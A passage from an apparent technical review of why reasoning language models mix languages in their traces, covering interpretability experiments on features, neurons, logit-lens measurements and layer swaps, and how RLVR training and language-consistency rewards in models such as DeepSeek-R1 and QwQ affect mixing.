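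Similar hidden states could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3 as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. They used the vector difference between its hidden states for the English words "Good" and "Bad". This shifted sentiment about as well as vectors from the text's own language, with little loss of fluency or relevance.

They also tested sums. When Llama 3 was about to complete "4=1+" with a 3, they added a vector, built from English number words, that pushed the 3 towards a 2. At the best strength, more than 90% of the outputs contained the smaller number and then corrected for it, as in "4=1+2+1". So an edit made with English words can change a calculation written in digits. This suggests that later steps in a reasoning trace could use a result whatever language the model wrote it in, although one-line sums are much simpler than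 a full trace.

### The opposite of "small"

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of a hidden state represent the concept and which represent the language. This is a separate network that rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Chinese text or the idea of size.

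In 2025, Anthropic used a related method to trace how features affect one another in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The researchers gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, whose missing word was the opposite of "small". In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites combined to activate features for largeness. A parallel path tracked the language of the text, partly from the opening quotation mark at the end of the prompt, and activated features for answering in that language.

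The researchers then edited each part separately:

- **The operation.** They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **The word.** They replaced the smallness features with features for "hot", again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
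- **The language.** They replaced the features that track one language with those for another. The answer changed language and kept its meaning.

Replacing opposites with synonyms required a strong edit, with features set to six times their normal strength, although the effect began at around four times. The overlap between languages was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in every language's simplified diagram.

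The circuit also favored English. Its largeness features were linked more strongly to the English word than to the French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on extra language-specific features. This suggests how a Chinese trace might slip into English. A model that defaults to English would need a strong Chinese signal to keep writing Chinese, and it would switch to English if that signal weakened, even with nothing else pushing it toward English. However, this circuit comes from one short sentence in one Claude model, and nobody has shown that QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 works this way.

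*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar division in models trained on different mixtures of languages. The models used nearly identical representations across languages and separated the languages in the later layers, relying partly on a small set of language features that are active very often. Changing a few of these features in the final layers changed the output language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers replaced features in the first few layers instead. The two findings are compatible if early layers detect the language of the text and later layers use that information to choose between equivalent words.

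### Neurons tied to one language

Earlier research looked for individual neurons tied to particular languages. Each layer of a model has thousands of neurons in a part called the feed-forward network. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the hidden state. Setting the activation to zero removes only that neuron's contribution.

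*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured how often each neuron is active on text in seven languages and calculated the entropy of those rates. The entropy is 0.67 bits for a neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other six languages, and 2.81 bits for one that is equally active in all seven. The paper classed the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, excluding those that were rarely active in any language.

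In Llama-2 70B, this came to about 23,000 neurons. The second layer had around 7,000, each layer from 5 to 47 had only about 100, and each of the last four had more than 1,000. Over 5,000 responded specifically to Chinese, but just 836 to English. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model needs few dedicated neurons for English because English is its dominant language.

The team then set the Simplified Chinese neurons to zero and asked the model, in Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Everest. The answer began in Traditional Chinese characters, repeated its first sentence in English, and returned to Chinese. It also wrote Everest as 珠my朗ma峰, with Latin letters in place of two characters. The content hardly changed, and the climber was still excited at the summit.

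Random sampling didn't cause this mixture, because the team used greedy decoding. They also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already written and might lead it to restate a sentence in another language. But the unedited model stayed in Chinese under the same penalty.

The edit also made the Chinese answers worse. GPT-4's average rating of them fell from 4.30 to 2.46 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 4.18 when the team switched off random neurons. A model may switch to English because it has lost much of its ability to write Chinese, which is different from switching while that ability is intact. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) draws a related distinction between neurons that respond to a language and a model's default language, which it defines as the language the model commits to before the content constrains it. Counting how often a neuron is active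 identifies neurons that respond to a language but may not reveal the default. Setting activations to zero is also a crude edit. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces a neuron's activation with a language-neutral average while activating neurons for the target language.

No single neuron seems to determine the output language. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the opposites test on Llama 3.1 8B, using six words in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons that strongly encoded the language and only tens that encoded the word or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. The language neurons occurred throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers, and none of them controlled the output language alone.

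Identifying the right neurons is harder than these results suggest. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) removed Chinese and English neurons from 17 models ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Averaged over the two languages, removing a language's neurons damaged that language more than the other in every model. But this held for Chinese and English separately in only five models, and the details changed with the method of ranking neurons by importance. The evidence supports some specialisation by language in most models, but any list of "Chinese neurons" depends on how the researcher defined them.

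### Where a response goes into the wrong language

Language confusion, in which a model writes in the wrong language, is the closest well-studied phenomenon to language mixing. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues published a benchmark that covers 15 languages and counts how often this happens in whole responses, single lines and single words. They found high rates of confusion in models trained mainly on English, including Llama and Mistral models.

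Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, used the benchmark to study what happens inside Llama 3 8B. At each confusion point, the first token in the wrong language, they replaced the model's token with the one that a multilingual version of the same model had produced for that prompt. These are the shares of responses with every line in the right language.

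| Language of the prompt | Original model | One token replaced | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.3% | 57.3% | 88.8% |
| Hindi | 8.0% | 37.0% | 97.0% |
| Spanish | 73.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Average of 15 languages | 36.5% | 68.9% | 96.8% |

Correcting one token nearly doubled the average. This supports the idea that a model tends to continue in whatever language it has just written.

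In most of these failures, Llama 3 8B seems to have gone into English at or near the beginning and stayed there, so they probably don't resemble a switch in the middle of a trace. The original model passed on 36.5% of responses, and 39.9% of its lines were in the right language. If it had often started in the right language and switched later, the failed responses would have contributed many more correct lines.

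Nie and colleagues applied the tuned lens at the position just before the confusion point. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the response went wrong. In the last few layers, tokens in the right language overtook English in successful responses but not in failed ones. The team concludes that confusion occurs because the model fails to transition out of English.

The lens result is weaker than it looks, because the last layers were almost bound to show a difference. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and the team had sorted the responses by whether that output was in the right language. The more useful finding is that the two groups looked alike until late in the model, but this describes the failure without identifying a cause.

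Editing neurons provides better evidence. The team scored each neuron by how much it raised the log probability of the wrong-language token w:

importance = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

Here v is the neuron's contribution to the hidden state, and h is the hidden state without it. The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. Many of them might be useful for writing in general, so the team looked for neurons whose importance fell most in the multilingual version of the model.

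Setting 100 of these neurons to zero, out of nearly 460,000 in the model, raised the average share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8% across 14 languages other than English. The share rose from 24.0% to 89.4% for Chinese, but only from 23.5% to 40.3% for Korean. Zeroing the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important didn't change the average. Accuracy on a multilingual inference test fell by 1.5 percentage points, so the edit didn't badly damage the model's understanding.

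When Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese neurons in Llama-2, English appeared in a Chinese response. Removing these neurons, which promote English, from Llama 3 instead kept a Chinese response in Chinese. The output language seems to result from competing pushes on the hidden state, many of them late in the model. However, Llama 3 8B isn't a reasoning model, and long traces may add pressures absent from short answers.

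### What rises before a switch into Chinese

*SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study of sparse-autoencoder features, looks more directly at language mixing by following responses that start in one language and then switch. The responses came from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models and contained Chinese for no apparent reason. Switches into Chinese were more common in Thai and Arabic responses than in responses in the other languages tested. Lin and Jurgens found that Chinese dominated many reasoning traces for two of the same languages, so the pattern may not be specific to reasoning.

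For each model, the team identified the feature that was most active on Chinese text compared with other languages, then averaged its value at each position leading up to the first Chinese token. The average rose gradually up to the token just before the switch. In these models, then, a measurable internal change precedes the switch, while the visible text is still in the original language.

The averages cover only responses that switched, so they don't show how often the Chinese feature rises and falls again without any Chinese appearing. We therefore can't tell from them how well a rise would predict a switch. The feature would also rise if it simply tracked the probability of a Chinese token.

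To test whether the feature matters, Deng and colleagues subtracted it from the hidden state at the last layer, at the token just before the switch:

h ← h − λ · d

Here d is the direction of the Chinese feature, and λ sets how much of it to remove. Subtracting this feature made switching into Chinese less common, and larger values of λ reduced it further. Subtracting an English feature had little effect, so the reduction wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

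The edit is only one step from the output, though. Apart from the rescaling before the output step, subtracting d lowers a token's logit in proportion to how closely that token's row of U matches d. For a Chinese feature, this is close to lowering the logits of Chinese tokens directly. The experiment confirms that the feature contributes to the switch but doesn't show why the feature rose. Deng and colleagues needed large values of λ, and they suspect this is because earlier layers also carry Chinese features.

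They then tried to train the rise away. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a later version of this work, explains why ordinary fine-tuning is a poor remedy. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the example response but gives it no explicit signal against an unwanted switch. Deng and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ max(0, f − α)

In this formula, f is the value of a Chinese feature while the model processes text in another language, and α is that feature's average value for that language. The penalty is zero unless the feature rises above this average. With Llama 3.1 8B, 1.16% of responses switched into Chinese after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.28% with the penalty. The reduction was smaller for Qwen3-8B, from 0.96% to 0.66%. The penalty reduced switching by more than half in 23 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and language.

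Accuracy on general benchmarks changed by a few points in either direction, which is weak evidence about whether the switches had been useful. If only 1% of responses contain a switch, removing every switch would lower accuracy by only one percentage point, even if each one had turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

Deng and colleagues also tried strengthening the features of the original language, but this worked less well than suppressing the features of the language the model switched to. So these switches into Chinese seem to involve the activation of Chinese features more than a weakening of the original language. Switches into English may work differently, if English is a model's default when no other signal is strong enough.

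### Near-ties, sampling and the length of a trace

Neurons and features only change the probabilities of tokens. Whether the model switches language also depends on how it picks a token from those probabilities.

Suppose that a model is writing about triangles and has three candidates for the next token. Two of them mean the same thing.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability if the logit of 相似 rises by 0.1 |
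|---|---|---|---|
| similar | 3.00 | 50.8% | 48.3% |
| 相似 ("similar") | 2.95 | 48.3% | 50.8% |
| opposite | −1.00 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Raising the Chinese word's logit by 0.1 is enough to make it the most likely word. The combined probability of the two words for "similar" stays at 99.1%, so the model is just as likely to express that meaning as before. The logit for "opposite" would have to rise by about 4, forty times as much, to match the top word's. At a near-tie like this, a slight increase in a Chinese feature could change the language of the trace without affecting its argument.

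Even when the other language is very unlikely at every token, a long trace gives it many chances. If the chance of a switch is 0.1% per token, and each token is independent of the others, then for a trace of 5,000 tokens:

P(at least one switch) = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

An answer of 500 tokens would have a 39% chance of containing a switch. A reasoning model could therefore mix languages in far more of its responses than an ordinary chat model just because it writes more. The share of problems with a switch is thus a poor basis for comparing models whose traces differ in length.

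Trace length alone doesn't explain why the models in Li and colleagues' table differ in how often they switch languages. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched on 8.8% of problems and QwQ-32B-Preview on 77.4%. At the same rate per token, QwQ's traces would need to be about 16 times as long to produce that gap. QwQ also wrote far fewer tokens between switches, so its rate per token was higher.

The amount of Chinese in a trace also depends on the chance of switching back. If a model has a 0.1% chance per token of switching to Chinese and a 1% chance per token of switching back, a Chinese passage lasts 100 tokens on average, and about 9% of a long trace is Chinese. If the chance of switching back is 50%, passages last two tokens on average and make up 0.2% of the trace. The number of passages is similar in both cases. R1-Zero is closer to the first pattern and DeepSeek-R1 to the second.

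Temperature strongly affects how often rare switches occur. Dividing the logits by the temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. If the odds favor an English token over a Chinese one by 999 to 1 at T = 1, they are about a million to 1 at T = 0.5 and about 100 to 1 at T = 1.5.

| Temperature | Chance of a switch per token | Expected switches in 5,000 tokens | Chance of at least one |
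|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 50 | almost 100% |

Real traces don't have the same odds at every token, but Marchisio and colleagues' results on temperature point the same way.

Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest before the draw. With p = 0.95, an English token at 99.9% reaches the threshold alone, so a Chinese token at 0.1% is discarded. In the triangle example, "similar" reaches only 50.8%, so 相似 can still be drawn. Top-p sampling therefore prevents most switches to very unlikely tokens but still allows switches between tokens with similar probabilities. If a model still mixes languages with p at 0.95, the switches come mainly from positions where the other language had a substantial probability or where the probability was spread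 over many tokens.

Under greedy decoding, a switch can occur only if a token in the other language has the highest score, so sampling noise can't explain the mixing that Li and colleagues recorded. Greedy decoding isn't always repeatable, because hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. This could change whether "similar" or 相似 is chosen, but only if their scores are nearly equal.

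A word from another language can have the highest score even when the original language is more likely overall. In the Chinese sentence about dividing by zero that ended in "undefined", suppose the English word had a probability of 40%, and the first tokens of 无意义 and 未定义 had 35% and 25%. Chinese would have a total probability of 60%, but it would be split between two wordings. Greedy decoding would therefore switch to English every time, while ordinary sampling would switch only 40% of the time.

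## Whether the written trace mirrors the hidden layers

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, made the most direct attempt so far to connect the language of a reasoning trace with the model's hidden states. They compared the scripts in reasoning models' traces with the scripts that the logit lens shows inside the same models. The two were correlated, and the team concluded that language mixing reflects the models' internal preferences. But the same correlation would appear even if the middle layers had no influence on the language of the trace, and experiments from 2026 suggest that the later layers matter more.

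### When models mix languages

Wang and colleagues used two sets of problems. The first consists of knights-and-knaves puzzles, which have only two kinds of character. Knights make only true statements, and knaves make only false ones. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that both of them are knights. B can't be a knight, because A would then be a knight too and A's statement would be false. So B is a knave and A is a knight. The puzzles were run in six languages and had two to eight characters, which gives seven levels of difficulty. Each extra character doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 4 up to 256. The second set consists of exam questions on 18 subjects in 15 languages.

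They measured mixing by running a language detector on each line of a trace. This works when the trace for a Hindi problem switches to English for a paragraph, but a detector that assigns one language to each line will miss a single English word in a Chinese line. It would mostly miss switches like the "undefined" that Li and colleagues found in a QwQ trace, so the results describe whole-line switches better than isolated words.

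The models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. They also mixed more on harder puzzles, and on the exam questions they mixed more in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Their final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the written language follows the middle layers. A model that reasons in English about a Hindi question usually returns to Hindi for the answer. If the middle layers determined the language, their language bias would have to change exactly when the answer begins. It seems more likely that the models learned separate habits for traces and answers, since people read the answers and developers have good reason to keep them in the user's language.

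A later study found that the effect of difficulty varies widely. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave five reasoning models maths problems at four levels of difficulty in eight languages. The prompts told the models which language to reason in. These are the shares of traces in the requested language for four model-language pairs.

| Model | Requested language | Easiest level | Harder level |
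|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | English | about 100% | about 100% (fourth) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Russian | 97.1% | 86.7% (fourth) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% (second) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Arabic | 0% | 0% (fourth) |

The collapse in Telugu may look more sudden than it was, because the score counts each trace as a single language. If the detector labels each trace by its majority language, and every trace moves from 60% Telugu to 40%, the score falls from 100% to 0%.

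Answers didn't always stay in the right language either. On Chinese problems, the share of OLMo-3-7B-Think's answers in Chinese fell from 77.6% at the easiest level to 13.9% at the next. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking kept at least 90% of its answers in the right language for all eight languages, even at the hardest level, although its traces fell below 90% in five. Shafique and Marchisio describe such changes as a move towards the model's dominant internal language, but they measured only the written text.

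### Scripts inside the model

Wang and colleagues recorded the script of the token that the logit lens ranked first at each layer. On Hindi prompts, Latin tokens dominated in most layers, and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, became prominent only in the last ones. This resembles the English phase that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2, but in models that write long traces. Recording scripts also removes the need for test words with one correct translation, which earlier logit-lens studies depended on.

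The team then compared the scripts in the hidden layers with those in the traces across levels of difficulty. They measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 if two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Across three models, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 for Arabic and from 0.88 to 0.94 for Hindi.

These correlations are high, but each is based on at most seven points, one for each level of difficulty. With seven points, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. The lowest Arabic correlation is just below this threshold, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.96. The Hindi correlations are above it, although the interval for 0.88 is wide, from about 0.38 to 0.98. The team's layer-by-layer plot shows only three levels. With three points, the threshold would be 0.997, which is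 higher than any of these correlations.

### Other reasons for the correlation

A larger sample wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that any two quantities that rise with difficulty will correlate with each other. A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for difficulty:

r(h, t | d) = (r(h, t) − r(h, d) · r(t, d)) / √((1 − r(h, d)²)(1 − r(t, d)²))

Suppose a script's share in the hidden layers and its share in the trace have a correlation of 0.90, and each has a correlation of 0.95 with difficulty. The partial correlation between the two shares, controlling for difficulty, is then (0.90 − 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²), or about −0.03. A correlation as high as those for Hindi could therefore vanish after this adjustment. Comparing individual traces at the same difficulty level would be a better check, because it would hold difficulty fixed and provide many more data points.

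Trace length could produce such a pattern, because harder problems usually lead to longer traces. If a model rarely switches back from English, the share of English will grow with the length of the trace, even if the chance of switching to English at each token stays constant.

The last layers would then carry this change into the hidden-layer measurements. Just before a model writes a Latin token, its last layers have to favour Latin tokens, or it wouldn't write one. Imagine a model with 40 layers. On Hindi prompts, the lens always shows Latin tokens in the first 35, and the last five show the script of the next token. Averaged over all the layers, the Latin share is:

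hidden share = (35 + 5 × trace share) / 40

The hidden share is 90% when the trace is 20% Latin and 97.5% when the trace is 80% Latin. The correlation is exactly 1, although nothing in the first 35 layers has changed. Leaving the last layers out of the average would avoid this problem. The result also depends on which token positions are averaged, and Wang and colleagues don't specify theirs.

The example also shows that a high correlation doesn't mean the two shares are similar. In the imaginary model, one quadruples while the other rises by less than a tenth.

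Script is also a coarse measure of language. A Latin-script token may be English, French, Swahili or a variable name, so if Latin tokens dominate on Hindi prompts, English doesn't necessarily dominate. In the early layers, the prevalence of Latin tokens may not reflect any language preference. If the lens is as uninformative there as it was in the first half of Llama-2, the top token is close to arbitrary, and its script mostly reflects which scripts have the most tokens in the vocabulary.

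Arabic and Hindi prompts provide a sharper test because Lin and Jurgens found that the traces models wrote in response were often mainly in Chinese. If traces mirror the middle layers, Han tokens should lead in the middle layers of those models. If Latin tokens still lead, the traces don't follow the middle layers.

### When the trace changes and the middle layers don't

Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, came closest to repeating the comparison under controlled conditions. They took correct English solutions to about 7,200 grade-school maths problems and made two other versions of each, one translated into the target language and one in English with only names and key terms translated. They fine-tuned separate copies of small models on each version. They tested the hidden layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, with Korean as the target language. Korean suits this test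 because hardly any other language uses its script.

The copy trained on mixed solutions wrote traces that were 12.6% Korean on easier problems and 1.0% on harder ones. The team used the logit lens to measure the total probability of Korean tokens at each layer, averaged over everything the model wrote. The late layers showed some Korean on the easier problems and little on the harder ones, while the middle layers showed no clear difference between the two sets. Kwon and colleagues consider this consistent with the link that Wang and colleagues reported, but say it doesn't identify a shared mechanism or an internal reasoning language.

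The imaginary 40-layer model would also produce this result. When the written language changed, the late layers changed with it, and the middle layers stayed much the same. But the result comes from one small model in one language, and averaging could hide a brief change in the middle layers before each Korean word.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports a similar result for a larger change in trace language. It compares Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training on Japanese text, with a model trained from Swallow to reason in Japanese. On a set of science questions in English, none of Swallow's traces contained hiragana, a script used only for Japanese, while all of the second model's did. Yet at the first token of the trace, the two models had a similar balance between English and non-English tokens in all but the last few layers.

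However, manual inspection showed that the new model's tokens were mostly Japanese from the early layers onward, while Swallow's included many Chinese ones. A measure that groups Chinese and Japanese together would miss this difference, so the middle layers may have changed in ways the curves don't show.

Replacing layers gives causal evidence. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) started with Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. They trained one copy to reason in French and another in English, each on about 10 billion tokens. They then replaced blocks of ten consecutive layers in the French model with the corresponding layers from the English one.

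The traces remained almost 100% French as long as the swapped block ended at or before layer 22. When it extended further, the share of French traces fell sharply. Swapping in the English model's layers 13 to 22 made the French model more accurate, while layers from the German or Chinese model did not. A model can therefore use middle layers trained on English reasoning and still write its trace in French.

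The same swap had a different effect on a model trained to reason in Chinese. With layers 13 to 22 from the English model, roughly 60% of its traces started in Chinese and switched to English partway through. Swapping only layers 13 to 20 restored the Chinese traces completely. So with layers 13 to 20 taken from the English model, the team could produce or prevent language mixing in this model by changing only layers 21 and 22.

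This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns where the layers came from and doesn't show which language their hidden states favour. Training had changed the middle layers in fairly similar ways whatever the language, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 between the changes (1 would mean the same direction). The French model's own middle layers may already have favoured English. If so, the swap left that preference in place, and the traces stayed in French.

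### The route to the answer

The language of a trace can also vary without much change in how the model arrives at an answer. Liu and colleagues got three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to reason in 11 languages by starting each trace with a phrase in the chosen language. At each layer, they recorded how highly the logit lens ranked the correct answer, which was a number and so was the same in every language. Within each model, the curves of rank across layers had very similar shapes for all 11 languages.

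Hidden states from traces in widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, were closer to those from English traces than those from Telugu and Japanese traces were. German hidden states were nearly as close to English when the model got the problem wrong as when it got it right, so the similarity wasn't just a result of reaching the same answer. Liu and colleagues infer an English-centred pathway, but the curves alone support only a shared one, since a number isn't specific to any language.

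Researchers also cut traces short and asked the models for the answer immediately. On grade-school problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese, the models were right about 20% of the time with no trace at all. Some of these answers came from memory, because when the researchers changed one number in such questions, the models without a trace still gave the old answer in roughly 30% of cases. On competition problems, the models rarely gave the correct answer before the trace had stated it. So a model may have worked out the answer to an easy problem before writing it down, but on hard problems, where mixing is often heaviest, it depends much more on the text of the trace.

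### Testing one token at a time

To find out whether a hidden preference causes a switch, researchers would need to examine individual switches and the tokens just before them. The test could work like this:

1. Collect many traces and mark the first token of each switch.
2. For each switch, find positions in traces on the same problem where the model was writing the same language and didn't switch. Match them for things like the start of a line.
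3. Measure the language preference of the middle layers over the preceding 20 or so tokens, using the logit lens and at least one method that doesn't rely on the vocabulary.
4. Check whether that preference predicts a switch.

A simple model for the last step is:

log-odds of a switch within 20 tokens = a + b·m + c·o + d·n

Here m is the strength of the middle layers' preference for the other language, o is the probability the output currently gives that language, and n is the number of tokens written so far. Comparing positions within one problem holds difficulty fixed, and including n controls for trace length. If b is clearly above zero, the middle layers contain information about the coming switch that isn't visible in the output. If b is close to zero, their preference may be real but doesn't explain when the switch happens. Researchers should also fit the model without o, because controlling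 for o could hide the effect of a preference that acts immediately through the output.

A language preference in the middle layers could predict a switch without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, researchers would have to weaken the preference shortly before a switch and see whether the model stayed in its original language. An equally large edit in an unrelated direction would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

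No study published by late 2026 appears to have run this test on reasoning traces. The closest work is Deng and colleagues' study of Chinese features, which *Qwen-Scope* extends, but it covers ordinary responses and includes no matched positions where the model stayed in its original language. Nie and colleagues did include responses that stayed in the right language, and found that English dominated the middle layers of Llama 3 8B whether or not the response did so. If reasoning models behave the same way, b will be close to zero.

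## How training produces language mixing

Language mixing differs most between models at different stages of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often increases it, because a correct answer earns the same reward whatever language the reasoning trace is in. Fine-tuning on traces in one or two languages can also increase mixing, as can a badly designed reward for staying in one language.

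### Why outcome rewards leave the language free

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model has to predict every token of an example trace. If the example is in Korean and the model expects an English word, training corrects the prediction. In RLVR, two traces that lead to the same answer get the same reward. The reward still changes how the model writes its traces, because the answer usually depends on them, so *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) slightly overstates the contrast with SFT when it describes RLVR as putting no optimisation pressure on the trace.

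Even this indirect pressure can be weak. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its trace by cutting the trace short at different points, and concluded that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that the trace matters. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a cybersecurity model, describes traces degenerating because the checking programs looked only at final answers. The report doesn't discuss language, but a reward based only on final answers doesn't check the trace's language either.

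Most of the experiments on language use a training method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to one question, and a program gives each a reward r. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, A, is called the advantage. Training makes the whole answer, including every token of its trace, more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

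Suppose a model writes eight answers to a Chinese question. Four have traces that mix in English, and three of those are correct. The other four are entirely in Chinese, and two of those are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The averages for the two kinds of trace are:

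- mixed: (3 × 0.77 − 1.29) / 4 ≈ +0.26
- Chinese only: (2 × 0.77 − 2 × 1.29) / 4 ≈ −0.26

Training on this group makes mixing more likely, whether or not the English words contributed to the correct answers. For example, if one trace succeeded because of a clever substitution and also happened to contain the word "undefined", GRPO reinforces both the substitution and the word.

Luck alone often produces such a difference. If mixed and Chinese-only answers were equally good, each with a 62.5% chance of being correct, one kind would still score higher than the other in about 72% of groups like this one. These differences should roughly cancel out over many groups, but if they don't, nothing in the reward pushes the share of mixed traces back to where it was. That share can drift, much as a gene with no effect on survival can spread through a small population by chance.

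GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which could in principle prevent the language from changing. But DeepSeek-AI gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. When an answer has become more probable than it was under the reference, the penalty lowers its probability with a strength of 0.001 × (1 − p_ref / p), where p_ref and p are the answer's probabilities under the reference and current models. This strength can never exceed 0.001, while the average push towards mixing in the example is 0.26 on the same scale.

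### DeepSeek's attempt to stop it

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example traces. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but that its traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI worked against mixing at every stage:

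1. **Starting examples.** The team collected correct, readable traces from R1-Zero, filtered them for language mixing, and had another model translate the reasoning into the language of the question. They fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of the resulting examples.
2. **First round of reinforcement learning.** They added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language.
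3. **Second fine-tuning.** They gathered about 600,000 correct reasoning traces from the model and discarded those with mixed languages.
4. **Second round of reinforcement learning.** They used the language reward again. Traces still often mixed languages during this training, particularly when the prompts covered several languages.

Suppose such a reward adds 1 to the score of each Chinese-only trace in the example group, and adds to each mixed trace's score the fraction of its words that are Chinese. The reward's effect then depends on how much English the mixed traces contain.

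| Reward | Average advantage, mixed | Average advantage, Chinese only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Plus language share, mixed traces 90% Chinese | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Plus language share, mixed traces 50% Chinese | −0.26 | +0.26 |

The reward strongly discourages long passages in English but barely penalizes isolated words. This may partly explain why, in Li and colleagues' measurements, R1 inserts single English words where R1-Zero writes longer stretches. When all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, however, their rewards differ only by language, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. A single trace with 0.4% English words among seven with none would have an advantage of −2.65. The reward therefore penalizes mixing most on problems the model always or never solves, and least on those it solves about half the time.

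DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of suppressing language mixing on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not on R1. A language reward kept this model's language consistency stable, whereas consistency fell steadily during training without it. With the reward, performance was about the same on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss because people found the traces easier to read. Later papers often cite R1 as evidence that suppressing language mixing harms reasoning, but the experiment was smaller than a reader of those papers would expect.

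All the questions in R1's reinforcement learning were in Chinese or English, so the reward could not train the model to keep its reasoning in Hindi or French. DeepSeek-AI warns that R1 may reason and even answer in English when the question is in another language.

### Comparing models from different stages

Li and colleagues tested models from each stage of training on the MATH500 problems to see which stage is responsible for language mixing. These are the shares of Chinese problems on which each model switched language at least once.

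| Model | Training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR, later release | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RLVR, with language reward | 27.1% |

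With English prompts, none of the four Qwen models switched on more than 0.6% of problems.

The Qwen rows fit an account in which pretraining leaves some mixing, fine-tuning on tidy examples suppresses it, and RLVR sharply increases it again. Longer traces can't explain the jump to 77.4%, because Li and colleagues prompted the earlier models to reason at length, and QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese responses were only about 2.4 times as long as the instruct model's.

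QwQ-32B wrote the longest responses of the four models but switched languages on far fewer problems than the preview version. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen added some constraint on language. On the problems where QwQ-32B did switch, however, it averaged about 21 switches, against about 9 for the preview.

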